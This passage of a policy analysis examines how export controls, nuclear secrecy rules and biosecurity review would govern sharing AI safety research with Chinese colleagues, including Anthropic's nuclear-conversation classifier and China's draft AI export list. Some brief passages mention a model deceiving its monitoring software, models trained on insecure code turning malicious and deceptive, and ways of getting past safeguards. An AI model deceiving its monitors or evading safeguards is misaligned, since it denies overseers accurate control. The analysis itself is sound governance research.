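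The questions, answers and reports from AI safety tests may contain controlled information, such as unpublished knowledge about producing a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Many of the leading specialists are foreign. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) explain in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that an American tester in Washington who sends results to a British colleague in California may be exporting them to Britain. The exemptions for published information and fundamental research often don't apply, because companies keep these results confidential and a model may combine public facts into something that nobody has published.

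Suppose a laboratory has four weeks to test a new model and hires two toxin specialists, one from Canada and one from Singapore. Canada belongs to the Australia Group, whose 43 members coordinate export controls on chemical and biological materials, and the Commerce Department lets Americans share much of the controlled information about these materials with members' citizens without a licence. Singapore is not a member, so the Singaporean may need a licence, which can take a month or more, and by then the test would be over. If the questions touched on agents modified for military use, the State Department's stricter weapons rules would apply, and the Canadian would need permission too.

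The laboratory could use only Americans, but it would lose some of the best people. It could also delay the release or leave out the most sensitive questions. Bloomfield and colleagues fear that competition will push companies towards shorter or weaker tests, and a model might then reach the public with a dangerous ability nobody noticed.

The existing rules offer a partial remedy because both departments can issue authorisations that last several years and cover repeated exchanges with named people. A laboratory that uses the same specialists for every model would wait only once, though it would have to apply again whenever it needed somebody new.

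Commerce rules also forbid Americans anywhere in the world to do anything they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think this should not cover a tester who gets a model to describe such a weapon to stop it from doing so again, but BIS has not explicitly said so, and a cautious tester might therefore avoid the most important questions.

It is hard to say how often this has weakened a real test. Bloomfield and colleagues do not name a test that a company delayed or an expert it left out. Their best evidence is an October 2025 submission to the White House in which OpenAI listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". OpenAI asked for a general authorisation to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without individual licences. This request is more believable than companies' usual complaints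 about regulation because such testing costs OpenAI money and can delay its products.

The rules also give companies a reason to test. If a foreign user obtained controlled information from a public model, its developer might be responsible for an illegal export. Bloomfield and colleagues want to keep that incentive while making the tests easier to run. They propose clear official guidance and an exemption for approved organisations, which would have to screen their staff, keep records and accept audits. They suggest that the exemption might cover only people from low-risk countries. That would presumably solve the problem for the specialist from Singapore, but a Chinese scientist would still need a licence for each exchange or a longer-lasting authorisation that named her.

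### The NeurIPS submission rule

Sanctions law is separate from export control, but it briefly threatened an even more ordinary kind of exchange, the submission of conference papers. NeurIPS is one of the largest AI research conferences and received more than 21,500 papers in 2025. In March 2026, its handbook for authors linked to a US government sanctions search tool and barred submissions from the institutions the tool covered. The ban would have affected researchers at Tencent and Huawei, who regularly present work there, according to a *Wired* report excerpted in Briefly's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*.

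China's largest federation of scientists and engineers announced a boycott that same week, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*. The organisers then corrected the link and apologised. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a misunderstanding between its foundation and its lawyers, and explained that the tool covered far more restrictions than the conference had to follow. The corrected policy welcomes papers from all "compliant institutions and individuals", as in earlier years.

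By the organisers' own account, the law did not require the broader ban. Their mistake is understandable, because the foundation faces penalties for admitting the wrong institution but none for excluding too many. The government had once made a similar mistake. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports that in 2004 the Treasury's sanctions office reversed a ruling that would have made journals get permission to edit papers from embargoed countries, including Iran and Cuba.

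The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) found in April that, even after the correction, Chinese scientists worried about losing access to international conferences without warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on US-China relations, told *Wired* that it would now be hard to keep basic AI research out of politics. He also thought the United States benefits when Chinese researchers come to NeurIPS. The ban would have been a poor way to protect American knowledge, because NeurIPS publishes the papers it accepts. Huawei's researchers could have kept reading American work while Americans saw less of theirs.

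## Where the three regimes do not fit machine learning research

The US government has so far regulated AI research mainly through export controls. Several researchers have also suggested borrowing from biological review and nuclear secrecy. Those regimes rely on conditions such as slow discovery, scarce materials and dependence on federal money, but machine learning research lacks several of them.

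### Proposals to extend the biology and nuclear rules

In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) proposed treating research on language models as dual-use research of concern. They argued that cheap ways of building language models were opening AI to many more people, as standardised biological parts had done for genetic engineering. They also pointed out that nothing in the 2004 definition of such research limits it to the life sciences.

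They then adapt biology's list of seven dangerous effects to AI. Weakening a vaccine becomes outpacing watermarks and fact-checkers. Changing which hosts an agent infects becomes reducing the resources an attack requires, so that more people can carry it out. Making a population more susceptible becomes making people depend on AI-written text.

This works less well as a filter than the original did, because AI has no list of agents that would immediately rule out most projects. Nearly any capable language model would match several of the AI versions, and Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude that research on such models in general qualifies. A reviewer would still have to decide which of many thousands of papers to worry about. Grinbaum and Adomaitis do not want to ban the research, and instead recommend standard tests for abuse, independent testers who try to make a model misbehave, and publication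 of the results alongside the model. They also think the label would have symbolic value by showing that politicians take the subject seriously.

The proposals that cite Restricted Data would go much further. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until people can do so safely. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks the current course of AI development will probably lead to human extinction. Under their treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above $10^{24}$ operations. Better methods can make up for less computing power, so the treaty would also restrict some research, including work on more efficient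 training and better AI chips. An international body would decide which research countries must monitor and which they must prohibit, and nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited research.

Scher and colleagues cite Restricted Data as a precedent for restricting ideas in advance. For enforcement inside the United States, they cite deemed-export rules and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets agencies forbid inventors to disclose or even use their inventions. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 ways to check that countries comply. One is review of papers before publication, for which he again cites the Atomic Energy Act.

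These precedents show that Congress has made a whole subject secret before. But Restricted Data was meant to keep knowledge from rivals, while under the treaty China would help enforce the rules. An official who wants to preserve an American lead over China therefore can't simply reuse the treaty's argument. Mark and Scher describe a policy closer to Restricted Data, in which the US government classifies sensitive AI research partly to keep valuable intellectual property from competitors.

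### Speed

One measure of AI progress is how much computing power it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that this amount falls threefold each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a similar rate from the falling cost of running models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that training needs fall severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate, which applies to developers reaching a level that others have already reached. This is the relevant case for a rival, but the estimate depends on subjective weights.

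The US board that reviews risky biology has 90 days for each proposal. In that time, the computing power needed for a given ability would fall by about 24 percent at a rate of threefold a year, 43 percent at tenfold and 64 percent at sixtyfold.

Another measure is how long people must wait to download a model as good as the best closed one. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026, compared with its earlier estimate of three. The lag is longer for skill in cyberattack and defence. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026, when the best open model on that measure came from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

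The estimated lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may be the better guide, since developers can't train on questions they have never seen. A 90-day review would use up three-quarters of a four-month lead, or about a third of a nine-month one.

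Writing the rules could take longer than applying them. Mark and Scher add up the usual steps for a major federal regulation. The White House can spend 90 days reviewing a draft, the public then gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second White House review can take another 90. If the agency wants to ask ten or more people or companies the same questions, it needs approval for the form, which can take up to 208 days. By the time the rules are final, their definitions might need rewriting. Congress can waive these steps, and the law already exempts some military, foreign affairs and emergency rules. The government can also act quickly, at least when it consults almost no one, as with the June 2026 order against Anthropic, which took effect the same day.

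### An illustration of what delay costs

An overall lead is a poor guide to how soon a rival will find any single result. The rival might find one trick next week and miss another for years. An example with invented numbers helps to illustrate this.

Suppose an American laboratory discovers how to detect when a model is hiding its intentions, and a Chinese laboratory would discover the same thing unaided in 180 days. Withholding the result makes a difference only during those 180 days. If a review takes 90 days, a refusal keeps the result from the Chinese laboratory for only 90 more days, while an approval delivers a useful safety method 90 days late.

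The table shows how much of the period is left when the decision comes, for different values of both numbers. Four years is roughly how long the United States kept the key idea of the hydrogen bomb from the Soviet Union.

| Length of review | Rival needs 60 days | Rival needs 180 days | Rival needs four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 77% | 92% | 99% |
| 90 days | None | 50% | 94% |
| 208 days | None | None | 86% |

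A late refusal still has some effect, because the rival also goes without the result during the review, but the review delays harmless results too. Suppose reviewers perfectly sort 100 results, five of which are dangerous. If the review takes 90 days and a rival needs 180 days to reach the same results independently, the review holds back the dangerous results for a total of 900 days and delays the harmless ones for a total of 8,550. It is worthwhile only if a day's protection from a dangerous result is worth at least 9.5 times a day's delay of a harmless one. With a 14-day review, the required ratio falls to about 1.5. If the rival needed four years, the required ratio for a 90-day review would be only about 1.2.

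Slow reviewers are therefore much less of a problem for nuclear secrecy than for AI secrecy. The reviewer also has to guess how long the rival would take to reach the same result, because she cannot realistically ask.

### Who would find it anyway

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to make that guess less arbitrary. They argue that publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use a result but not to find it themselves. They call this range a "Goldilocks zone", between amateurs who can't apply the result and leading laboratories that would have found it anyway.

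The best Chinese laboratories are probably near the top of that zone for most published methods. If so, keeping a method from them achieves less than keeping it from a small criminal group, yet rules based on nationality concentrate on China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Those figures are now old, so the lags in months above are a better guide to the present. The argument is limited, however, because many groups can rebuild a model from a paper but few could have had the original insight, as Shevlane and Dafoe point out.

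A common excuse for publishing is that somebody else soon will. If every researcher reasoned this way, nobody would hold anything back, so it is better to ask what rule the whole field should follow. This works within one country or among willing partners, but it doesn't help an American official much with a Chinese laboratory that is working on the same problem and won't follow her rule.

Espionage further shortens the time before rivals catch up. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the philosopher Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that key AI ideas would leak even under security as strict as that at Los Alamos. Rivals would stay close behind, and the leader would have little time for safety work.

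### Volume

Biological review deals with hundreds of cases a year, while NeurIPS alone received more than 21,500 papers in 2025. Reading them at two hours each would take 43,000 hours, or about 24 people working full time for a year.

Paying 24 reviewers is affordable, but it would be harder to find that many people who can recognise an important advance in someone else's speciality and would rather read papers than do research. They would also see only the papers for one conference, and none of the code, messages and conversations through which researchers share much of what they know. An AI regime could exempt whole fields from formal review, as the Atomic Energy Commission did, if officials could identify safe fields and those fields stayed safe long enough for the exemption to be useful.

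AI does a growing part of the research. Scher notes that the leading companies are automating the work of their own engineers and researchers, and he expects the balance to shift substantially from people to AI within several years. A company can copy an AI system that does research at will, and small models that run on ordinary computers are much harder to detect than people. Deemed-export control is based on the assumption that one person learns something from another. If an AI system designs an experiment, runs it and stores the result, the rule does not apply until a foreign national sees that result.

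Automation could also help reviewers, perhaps cutting a 90-day review to hours. Scher suggests that automated classifiers could check papers before publication, and that AI could screen a company's code for restricted work and report only what looks like a violation. Constant monitoring of an AI system would also raise fewer legal objections than constant monitoring of a human employee. But the screening model would have to know the subject well and resist attempts to trick it, and Scher lists both as unsolved difficulties.

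A fast classifier would still make mistakes. If one percent of those 21,500 papers were dangerous and the classifier wrongly flagged five percent of the rest, people would have to read more than 1,000 harmless papers while looking for the 215 dangerous ones.

### Chips, plutonium and copied files

Nuclear secrecy could fail without disaster because a bomb also needs plutonium or enriched uranium. The physical barrier is weaker for pathogens. Someone with a published method still has to grow the organism, but the equipment is cheap and widely available. Mark and Scher suggest that chips could play the role of fissile material in the future, and advances in algorithms the role of nuclear science.

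The comparison is partly right, because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Scher and colleagues therefore propose monitoring any cluster equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025.

Unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold every year. A training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 41 in five years, even if the chips themselves did not improve. Some advances come faster than the trend. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues see this as a reason to restrict research as well as chips, because otherwise home computers might eventually be enough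 to train a dangerous model.

Machine learning research often takes very little hardware. Scher reports a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. But many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so anyone trying to advance the frontier eventually needs more chips and becomes easier to notice.

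The bigger difference is that a finished model can be copied. Someone who steals a bomb design still has to build the bomb, but someone who steals model weights already has the finished model, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. Chip controls can limit how many copies a rival runs and how soon it trains a successor, but they can't compensate for stolen weights the way a lack of plutonium compensated for the published physics.

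### Private money and foreign staff

Biological review gets much of its force from federal grants. As Grinbaum and Adomaitis admit, AI developers do not depend on such money. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Withholding research grants for five years would hardly affect a company like that, but it could ruin a university group that studies AI safety on a federal grant. A copy of the biology policy would therefore put the most pressure on the people least likely to hold frontier secrets.

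This objection applies only to the biology model. Export control and Restricted Data rules bind private companies whether or not they take public money, and Anthropic obeyed the June 2026 order.

Both of those regimes would keep some of a company's staff away from its research. Scher thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, so losing even several hundred foreign specialists would hurt, and some of them would presumably take what they know to a competitor abroad.

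US officials have usually avoided that loss by exempting companies' own foreign employees, as they did for advanced chips. If a rule lets Chinese citizens work on a method inside an American company but forbids the company to discuss it with a Chinese university, its effectiveness depends heavily on those employees staying at the company.

### Telling a safety result from a capability result

A nuclear classifier can look up a topic in a guide, and a biologist can usually say which organism she plans to change and how. In AI, the same finding often counts as both safety and capability research, as the history of reinforcement learning from human feedback shows. Scher thinks it is inherently difficult to predict where a piece of research will lead. The field also has no good way to predict how a change in training will affect what a model can do.

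Mark and Scher mention an experiment that illustrates the difficulty. Researchers trained language models to write insecure computer code, and the models sometimes became malicious and deceptive in conversations unrelated to code. Developers can use this result as a valuable warning about training data, but someone who wants a malicious model can use it as a crude recipe. Reviewers would release the paper under a rule that permits safety research, but hold it under a rule that restricts anything that could help an attacker.

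To avoid this problem, the draft treaty restricts only research that would "materially advance" the world toward superintelligence or make cheating harder to detect. Specific applications such as medical diagnosis remain unrestricted. But many safety researchers are looking for a more reliable way to make models follow instructions, and such a method might count as an improvement in general training methods. The draft leaves such cases to its international body, which could change the categories as the field changes.

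Shevlane and Dafoe explain why copying another field's publication habits is risky. Security researchers usually publish software flaws after giving the maker time to write a fix, which works because the fix is often easy to write, removes the flaw completely and reaches users automatically. But for some viruses there is no vaccine to develop. In the nuclear case, publishing the blueprint of a centrifuge helps only the attacker, because it does not help anyone build a better bunker.

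Shevlane and Dafoe thought misuse of AI was often harder to defend against than attacks on software, because it tends to exploit social habits. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Research on defence can also help the attacker. The makers of Grover, a model that wrote fake news for researchers to study, also built a detector. When they used it to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect. From cases like these, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases.

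Their analysis mostly concerns deliberate misuse, and much of AI safety exchange concerns accidents. If a laboratory reports that a common training method teaches models to deceive their supervisors, only a few developers need to act, and they can change the method themselves. This case is much closer to a software flaw, which favours telling the developers. The comparison fails when no complete repair exists, as with tricks that bypass a model's safeguards. The report may then be more useful to attackers than to the developers who receive it.

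### Free speech

An American regime would also have to survive First Amendment challenges in court. Mark and Scher expect the amendment to protect academic AI research and probably commercial research. They think it also protects training algorithms, since people write, read and discuss them, but probably not model weights, which are instructions to a machine. They rely partly on a 1990s case in which Daniel Bernstein challenged the rule that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written as an academic project. He won in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court never ruled on the question, so it remains unsettled.

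An order forbidding someone to publish research is a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing a classified study and lost. Mark and Scher read that case as requiring the government to show that publication threatens "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The government persuaded one judge in the *Progressive* case that this standard was met, but it could cite the results of hydrogen bomb tests. Mark and Scher thought in September 2025 that a court would want similarly hard evidence about AI, and that none yet existed.

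A licensing system for releasing models would be easier for the government to defend if it set clear standards, decided promptly, allowed appeals to a court and bore the burden of justifying any refusal. The need for prompt decisions is another reason a slow review would be a problem.

Private exchange with foreigners has less legal protection than publication. In 2008 a federal court in Arizona refused to dismiss charges against an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software, although he argued that code is speech. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups how to resolve conflicts peacefully, without requiring proof that the groups were planning an attack. The second ruling may offer only limited support for restricting exchange with a Chinese university, which is not a terrorist group. Still, a screening regime designed to survive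 in court would probably restrict private sharing more than publication, as the deemed-export rule oddly does.

Even a rule that was constitutional would need a statute authorising it. Mark and Scher find that no agency now has the power to classify AI research in general. The Supreme Court expects Congress to clearly authorise agency decisions of such economic and political importance, and courts stopped deferring in 2024 to an agency's own reading of its powers.

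### What is still possible to guard

Supporters of secrecy can reply that most of these objections concern AI research as a whole, while the results that matter most come from a handful of companies. Those companies already publish less than they know, and their employees agree to confidentiality when hired. This avoids the constitutional problem because nobody is censoring them. The Atomic Energy Commission's contracts with centrifuge companies worked the same way.

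This reply is only partly right, because companies protect secrets that are worth money, and those may not be the dangerous ones. A company might guard a trick that saves two percent on training costs but publish a method for getting past safeguards. It might also keep a safety method secret because the method improves its product. Scher also doubts that corporate security would withstand a determined attack by a well-resourced state. An employee can memorize an algorithmic secret and leave with it, and Scher adds that these secrets are hard to protect because they are often small pieces of knowledge.

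Model weights are easier to control than algorithmic secrets. They are large files on known computers, and a company can limit who copies them and record each attempt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) treats the security of weights and the security of algorithmic secrets as separate research problems, which seems sensible because the two can leak in such different ways.

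Hazardous test data can be guarded in much the same way. A set of questions and answers about making a pathogen is a discrete object with a specific danger, and a reviewer can see why it should be locked up without a theory of AI progress. If the questions revealed how to design a nuclear weapon, they would already be Restricted Data. A tester may still remember what she read after the file is locked up, but several hundred detailed answers are much harder to remember than the advice to tell a model to think step by step.

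## Three screening tests applied to examples of AI safety exchange

Model weights and hazardous test data may be the easiest AI secrets to lock up, but much of what scientists bring to a joint meeting is harder to classify. Suppose Dr. Reyes, who works on safety at an American AI company, is preparing for a workshop in California with colleagues from Chinese universities and companies. She would like to share six items:

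- a paper on interpretability (working out how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour), which she will publish in the spring
- a training method that makes models follow safety rules more reliably and also improves their other work, which her company keeps secret
- a test set of unpublished questions and answers that measures whether a model knows how to make dangerous pathogens
- a filter that spots conversations about building nuclear weapons, which the company developed with a US government laboratory
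- a report on how one of the company's models deceived the software monitoring it
- a design for checking what a data centre's chips are doing, so that two governments could verify a limit on AI training

### What US law requires now

The deemed-export rule applies to what Reyes shows her Chinese colleagues because the workshop is in California. Emailing the same material to Beijing would be an ordinary export and would raise much the same licensing questions.

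She can share the interpretability paper under the fundamental research exclusion.

The training method is not exempt, because the company will not publish it. But the Commerce Control List probably has no entry for it, since even the unenforced 2025 rule covered weights and not methods. The method would then fall into the leftover category EAR99, and Reyes could explain it to most Chinese academics without a licence, though generally not to someone representing an organisation on the Entity List. Commerce could still step in with an is-informed letter, as it did with Anthropic. Until it does, her main obstacle is her employer's confidentiality agreement. The training method may therefore be one of the least regulated items, even though it is the one most likely to strengthen a Chinese laboratory's models.

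Unpublished answers about producing a pathogen can be controlled technology, so Reyes would probably need a licence to show the biological test set to a Chinese citizen. Getting the licence could easily take longer than the test itself. She could not share any part of the nuclear filter that reveals Restricted Data, and she would have to ask the government laboratory about the rest.

The incident report probably needs no licence if it only describes what happened. If the sender attached working attack code, she would have to check further. Scher notes that in 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, added "intrusion software" to its control list. Whether the chip design needs a licence depends on how detailed it is. A procedure for comparing a data centre's declared work with its electricity use contains little about chips, but the design of a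 circuit built into the chip to record its activity might reveal controlled chip technology.

### The same items under AI versions of the tests

None of these answers comes from a regime designed for AI safety. To see what such a regime might do, suppose officials adapted each of the three existing tests.

Under a product test, modelled on biological review, reviewers would hold an item if sharing it carried a substantial risk of giving someone a dangerous new ability. Under a subject test, modelled on Restricted Data, they would hold anything on a list of secret topics, whoever wrote it. The list assumed here includes training methods for leading models, weapons knowledge, chip design and ways around a model's safeguards. Under a recipient test, modelled on deemed-export control, Reyes would need a licence to share any unpublished AI technology with a Chinese citizen.

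| Item | Present US law | Product test | Subject test | Recipient test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability paper | Free to share | Share | Share | Share |
| Training method | Probably no licence | Hold | Hold | Licence |
| Biological test set | Probably a licence | Hold | Hold | Licence |
| Nuclear filter | No Restricted Data; ask the laboratory about the rest | Explain how it was built; hold the filter | Hold | Licence |
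| Incident report | Usually no licence | Share without attack details | Hold if it shows a way around safeguards | Licence |
| Chip-use design | Licence if it reveals controlled chip technology | Share | Hold if it reveals chip design | Licence |

These results are rough, and a differently written list of topics would change several of them. All three tests allow the paper and stop or delay the training method and the biological test set. Their results differ for the other three items, which are the ones two rival governments would have most reason to exchange.

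The product test does best on those three because reviewers can separate the useful part of an item from the dangerous part. But it depends on forecasts, which are weakest for the first two items. An engineer who understands why a model makes a mistake may be able to build a better model, so the interpretability paper could turn out to be a wrongful release. Reviewers might also withhold the training method because it raised scores in a small experiment, even though the benefit would have disappeared in a large one. If officials also copied the biology policy's heavy penalties and vague definitions, researchers would have reason to hold back much more than the table suggests.

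The subject test is quicker to apply, but it restricts reports that developers need. Any honest account of how a model deceived its monitor will explain how the monitor failed, which is on the list of secret topics. The test would therefore keep the incident report from developers who could avoid the same mistake. It can also miss dangers that are not on the list. Coronaviruses, for example, were missing from the 2012 list of agents.

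The recipient test treats all five unpublished items alike. This makes least sense for the chip-use design, which is meant to let rivals check each other, because Chinese officials are unlikely to rely on a system they can't examine. A licensing officer could consider this and approve sharing the design, but the rule itself treats the recipient's nationality only as a reason for caution. The test can also allow the release of something harmful, because it would stop applying to the training method once the company decided to publish it.

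### A nuclear filter built under secrecy rules

A filter like the one on Reyes's list already exists, and it is a rare case in which Restricted Data rules have governed an AI safety test. Anthropic built it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for American nuclear weapons. The two began working together in April 2024, and NNSA staff tried to get Claude models to reveal dangerous nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the company did not disclose the findings because they were sensitive.

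Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that, after a year of testing in a secure environment, NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team could read, and the company used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations automatically.

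The two sides then had to test the classifier, but NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. So Anthropic used example questions from NNSA to generate artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right.

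The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons questions, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2 percent of all the questions correctly. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test questions were about weapons. If there were about 300 questions, only around 80 were harmless, so the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 4 percent. That matters because nearly all real conversations about nuclear subjects are innocent.

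The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a share of real traffic. It flagged some conversations that were only about events in the Middle East, which a second system that reviews several flagged conversations together classified as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic has not published how many conversations the classifier flagged or missed in use, and the missed ones would be hard to count.

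Heidy Khlaaf is the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. In the institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear*, she argues more basically that the classifier has nothing to protect if Claude never saw nuclear secrets in training. This is a fair criticism of any claim that the classifier guards secrets. But the Nth Country physicists designed a credible bomb without secrets, so a model could be of some use to a bomb-maker without having been trained on any.

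Reyes would be unwise to give her Chinese colleagues the filter's classifier itself. Anyone with a copy could run thousands of questions through it and learn from the results which details American weapons scientists consider sensitive. France learned a good deal from "20 questions", and a copied classifier would allow an unlimited number. Anthropic can watch for such probing on its own computers but not on a laboratory's computers in Beijing.

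The method is much safer to explain. China's weapons scientists could write their own list of warning signs for a Chinese developer, which could then generate artificial questions and ask the scientists to check the labels. This would reveal no American secrets, just as the US government revealed none when it recommended locks for nuclear weapons in 1962. Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading AI companies, so that other developers could build similar filters with NNSA. A Chinese company could copy the procedure, though it could hardly work with NNSA itself.

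### How the verdicts compare with expert ratings

Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of safety research, rather than individual items, against the four risks of cooperation.

| Research area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Opens the way to sabotage or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
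| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification means checking claims about an AI system or its hardware. Protocols are written procedures, such as a company's safety rules or a standard for reporting incidents. Infrastructure includes shared computers and testing software, and evaluations are tests of what a model can do. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols suit cooperation best, but do not advise against the other two. The sixteen ratings are reasoned judgements, not measurements, and none is higher than moderate.

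Bucknall and colleagues agree with the table's verdict on the biological test set, which belongs under evaluations. They add that a good test for a dangerous ability lets anyone who wants that ability measure their progress towards it, a risk that a reviewer might overlook. They suggest that rivals work instead on less sensitive tests, such as whether a model produces false or biased statements.

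The chip-use design is a harder case because verification rates well, but the design may still need an export licence. Bucknall and colleagues accept that building checks into hardware could require deep knowledge of existing chips, and that inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security. They propose verifying only properties that all the parties already know about. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly over each other's territory using only certified sensors with an agreed resolution. Engineers are also developing hardware checks that do not depend on how a particular chip works. If Reyes's design required no knowledge of the chip's inner workings, it might pass every test except the recipient test.

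Bucknall and colleagues want countries to agree on what counts as an AI incident, which incidents developers must report, and who should receive which details. The favourable rating for the incident report applies to a blank form based on such an agreement, because that form would contain no secrets. A completed form might contain some, so somebody would still have to screen it. The form could make screening easier by keeping attack details in a separate section that reviewers could remove without delaying the rest. Existing public databases rely on news articles, so they miss incidents that companies do not disclose.

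The ratings are least useful for the training method. It falls outside all four areas, although Bucknall and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of the problem it presents. A screening regime that copied their categories would need a separate rule for such methods.

### China's own screen

The discussion so far covers only what Reyes may send. Her colleagues would presumably be expected to offer something in return, and the Chinese government is building its own controls on what they may share.

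On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export control list. The draft would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Public comment closed on November 15, but AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that exporters had to register certain transfers from the day the draft appeared.

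The thresholds for large models are quite specific. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, reports that a model's core technology would be restricted if the model met any one of these conditions:

- its training used at least $10^{26}$ operations, the same figure as in the abandoned American rule
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world

Other entries cover AI agents that can plan long tasks or work in large groups. China would also prohibit exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for using AI to find software flaws. These entries might cover some of the tools Chinese scientists use to study how to stop AI-assisted attacks. The draft also covers design technology for some advanced AI chips, so sharing a detailed system for verifying chip use could need permission from both governments.

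The list does not restrict a lot of ordinary contact. People abroad could still use Chinese models through apps and websites. Technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers is exempt, so 荣 expects little effect on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a top-ten model whose weights anyone can download. He says the controls are aimed at sales and licensing of technology, foreign takeovers, and the installation of unpublished models abroad. The background was Meta's attempt to buy Manus, which had developed its AI agent in China before moving to Singapore. Chinese regulators blocked the purchase in April 2026.

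A Chinese researcher has good reason not to be the first to find out how officials would treat a talk at a California workshop, even though a talk is not a sale or a takeover. Under travel rules in force since September 15, China can bar citizens from leaving if they break its technology export regulations, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that the rules were vague and that outsiders would learn how far they extend only from actual cases.

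Some of the people Reyes most wants to meet may not get to California. In May, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. In September the government extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, according to *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and neither gives the number of people affected or how often officials refuse. University scientists and nuclear researchers in China have faced similar limits for longer.

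Two screens together stop more than either does alone. If each government cleared 80 percent of the harmless items its own scientists proposed, and the decisions were independent, a project that needed one item from each side would go ahead 64 percent of the time. The decisions may not be independent, since a refusal by one government could easily provoke a refusal by the other. Even allies can obstruct each other, as with the Dutch licence for Ron Fouchier's bird flu paper.

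Published work is the easiest to share because both countries exempt it. The American exemption covers research that scientists intend to publish, while the Chinese draft exempts technology that is already public. Reyes could therefore discuss her interpretability paper in January and publish it in April, but a Chinese colleague with a similar paper on a restricted technology might be safer posting it before the workshop.

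### Parts worth borrowing

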